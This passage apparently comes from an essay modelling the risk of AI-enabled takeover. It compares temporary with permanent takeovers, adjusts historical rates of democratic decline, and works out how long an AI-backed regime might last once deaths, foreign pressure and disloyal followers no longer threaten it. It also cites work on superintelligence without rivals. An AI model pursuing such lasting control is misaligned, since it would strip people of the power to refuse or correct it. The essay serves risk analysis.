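Persuasion becomes the greater threat once *h* is above about 9, meaning that a temporary takeover is more than about 9% as bad as a permanent one. Giving violent takeovers a higher *h* to account for the deaths would raise that threshold slightly.

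Bostrom would put *h* far lower than 9. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives lie ahead, and sixty years of bad government would affect a tiny fraction of them. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a war that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would disagree, since a forty-year takeover would last for most of the life many of them have left.

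### Why past rates are a weak guide

Since 1994, 42% of the episodes in which a democracy declined have ended in a U-turn. The other 58% is a poor replacement for the invented 30%, because not having recovered yet is weak evidence that a country never will. If those declines were all permanent, the chance of a permanent takeover by persuasion would be 5.8% instead of 3%.

The rulers in those datasets were also mortal, had foreign rivals and needed followers. An AI might not share these weaknesses. *Stable totalitarianism* attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to outside forces, internal resistance or changing values, and suggests that future technology could help rulers overcome all three. North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948, through two successions, without such technology.

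Suppose deaths and successions, foreign pressure, and disloyal followers each account for a third of the 5.4% yearly risk that an ordinary autocracy ends. Removing the risk from deaths and successions would raise median survival from 12 or 13 years to about 19, and removing foreign pressure as well would raise it to about 38. If disloyal followers were no longer a risk either, nothing in the calculation would end the regime. The real shares are unknown, and no regime has been free of all three risks, so nobody has observed how long such a regime would last.

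A superintelligent system's rivals may matter most while people are losing their power to refuse. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers how people might avoid catastrophe from a system that does not care about them. It first assumes that people can punish the system, then that they cannot but the system has to compete with rivals for what people produce. In the worst case, the system has no rivals and no long-term stake in humanity's future.

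Past rates could also make an AI ruler look too secure. Unlike any human ruler, it would depend on a supply of advanced chips and have thousands of deputies with the same weakness. A hacker who found one flaw in the AI adviser might disable every copy in an afternoon.
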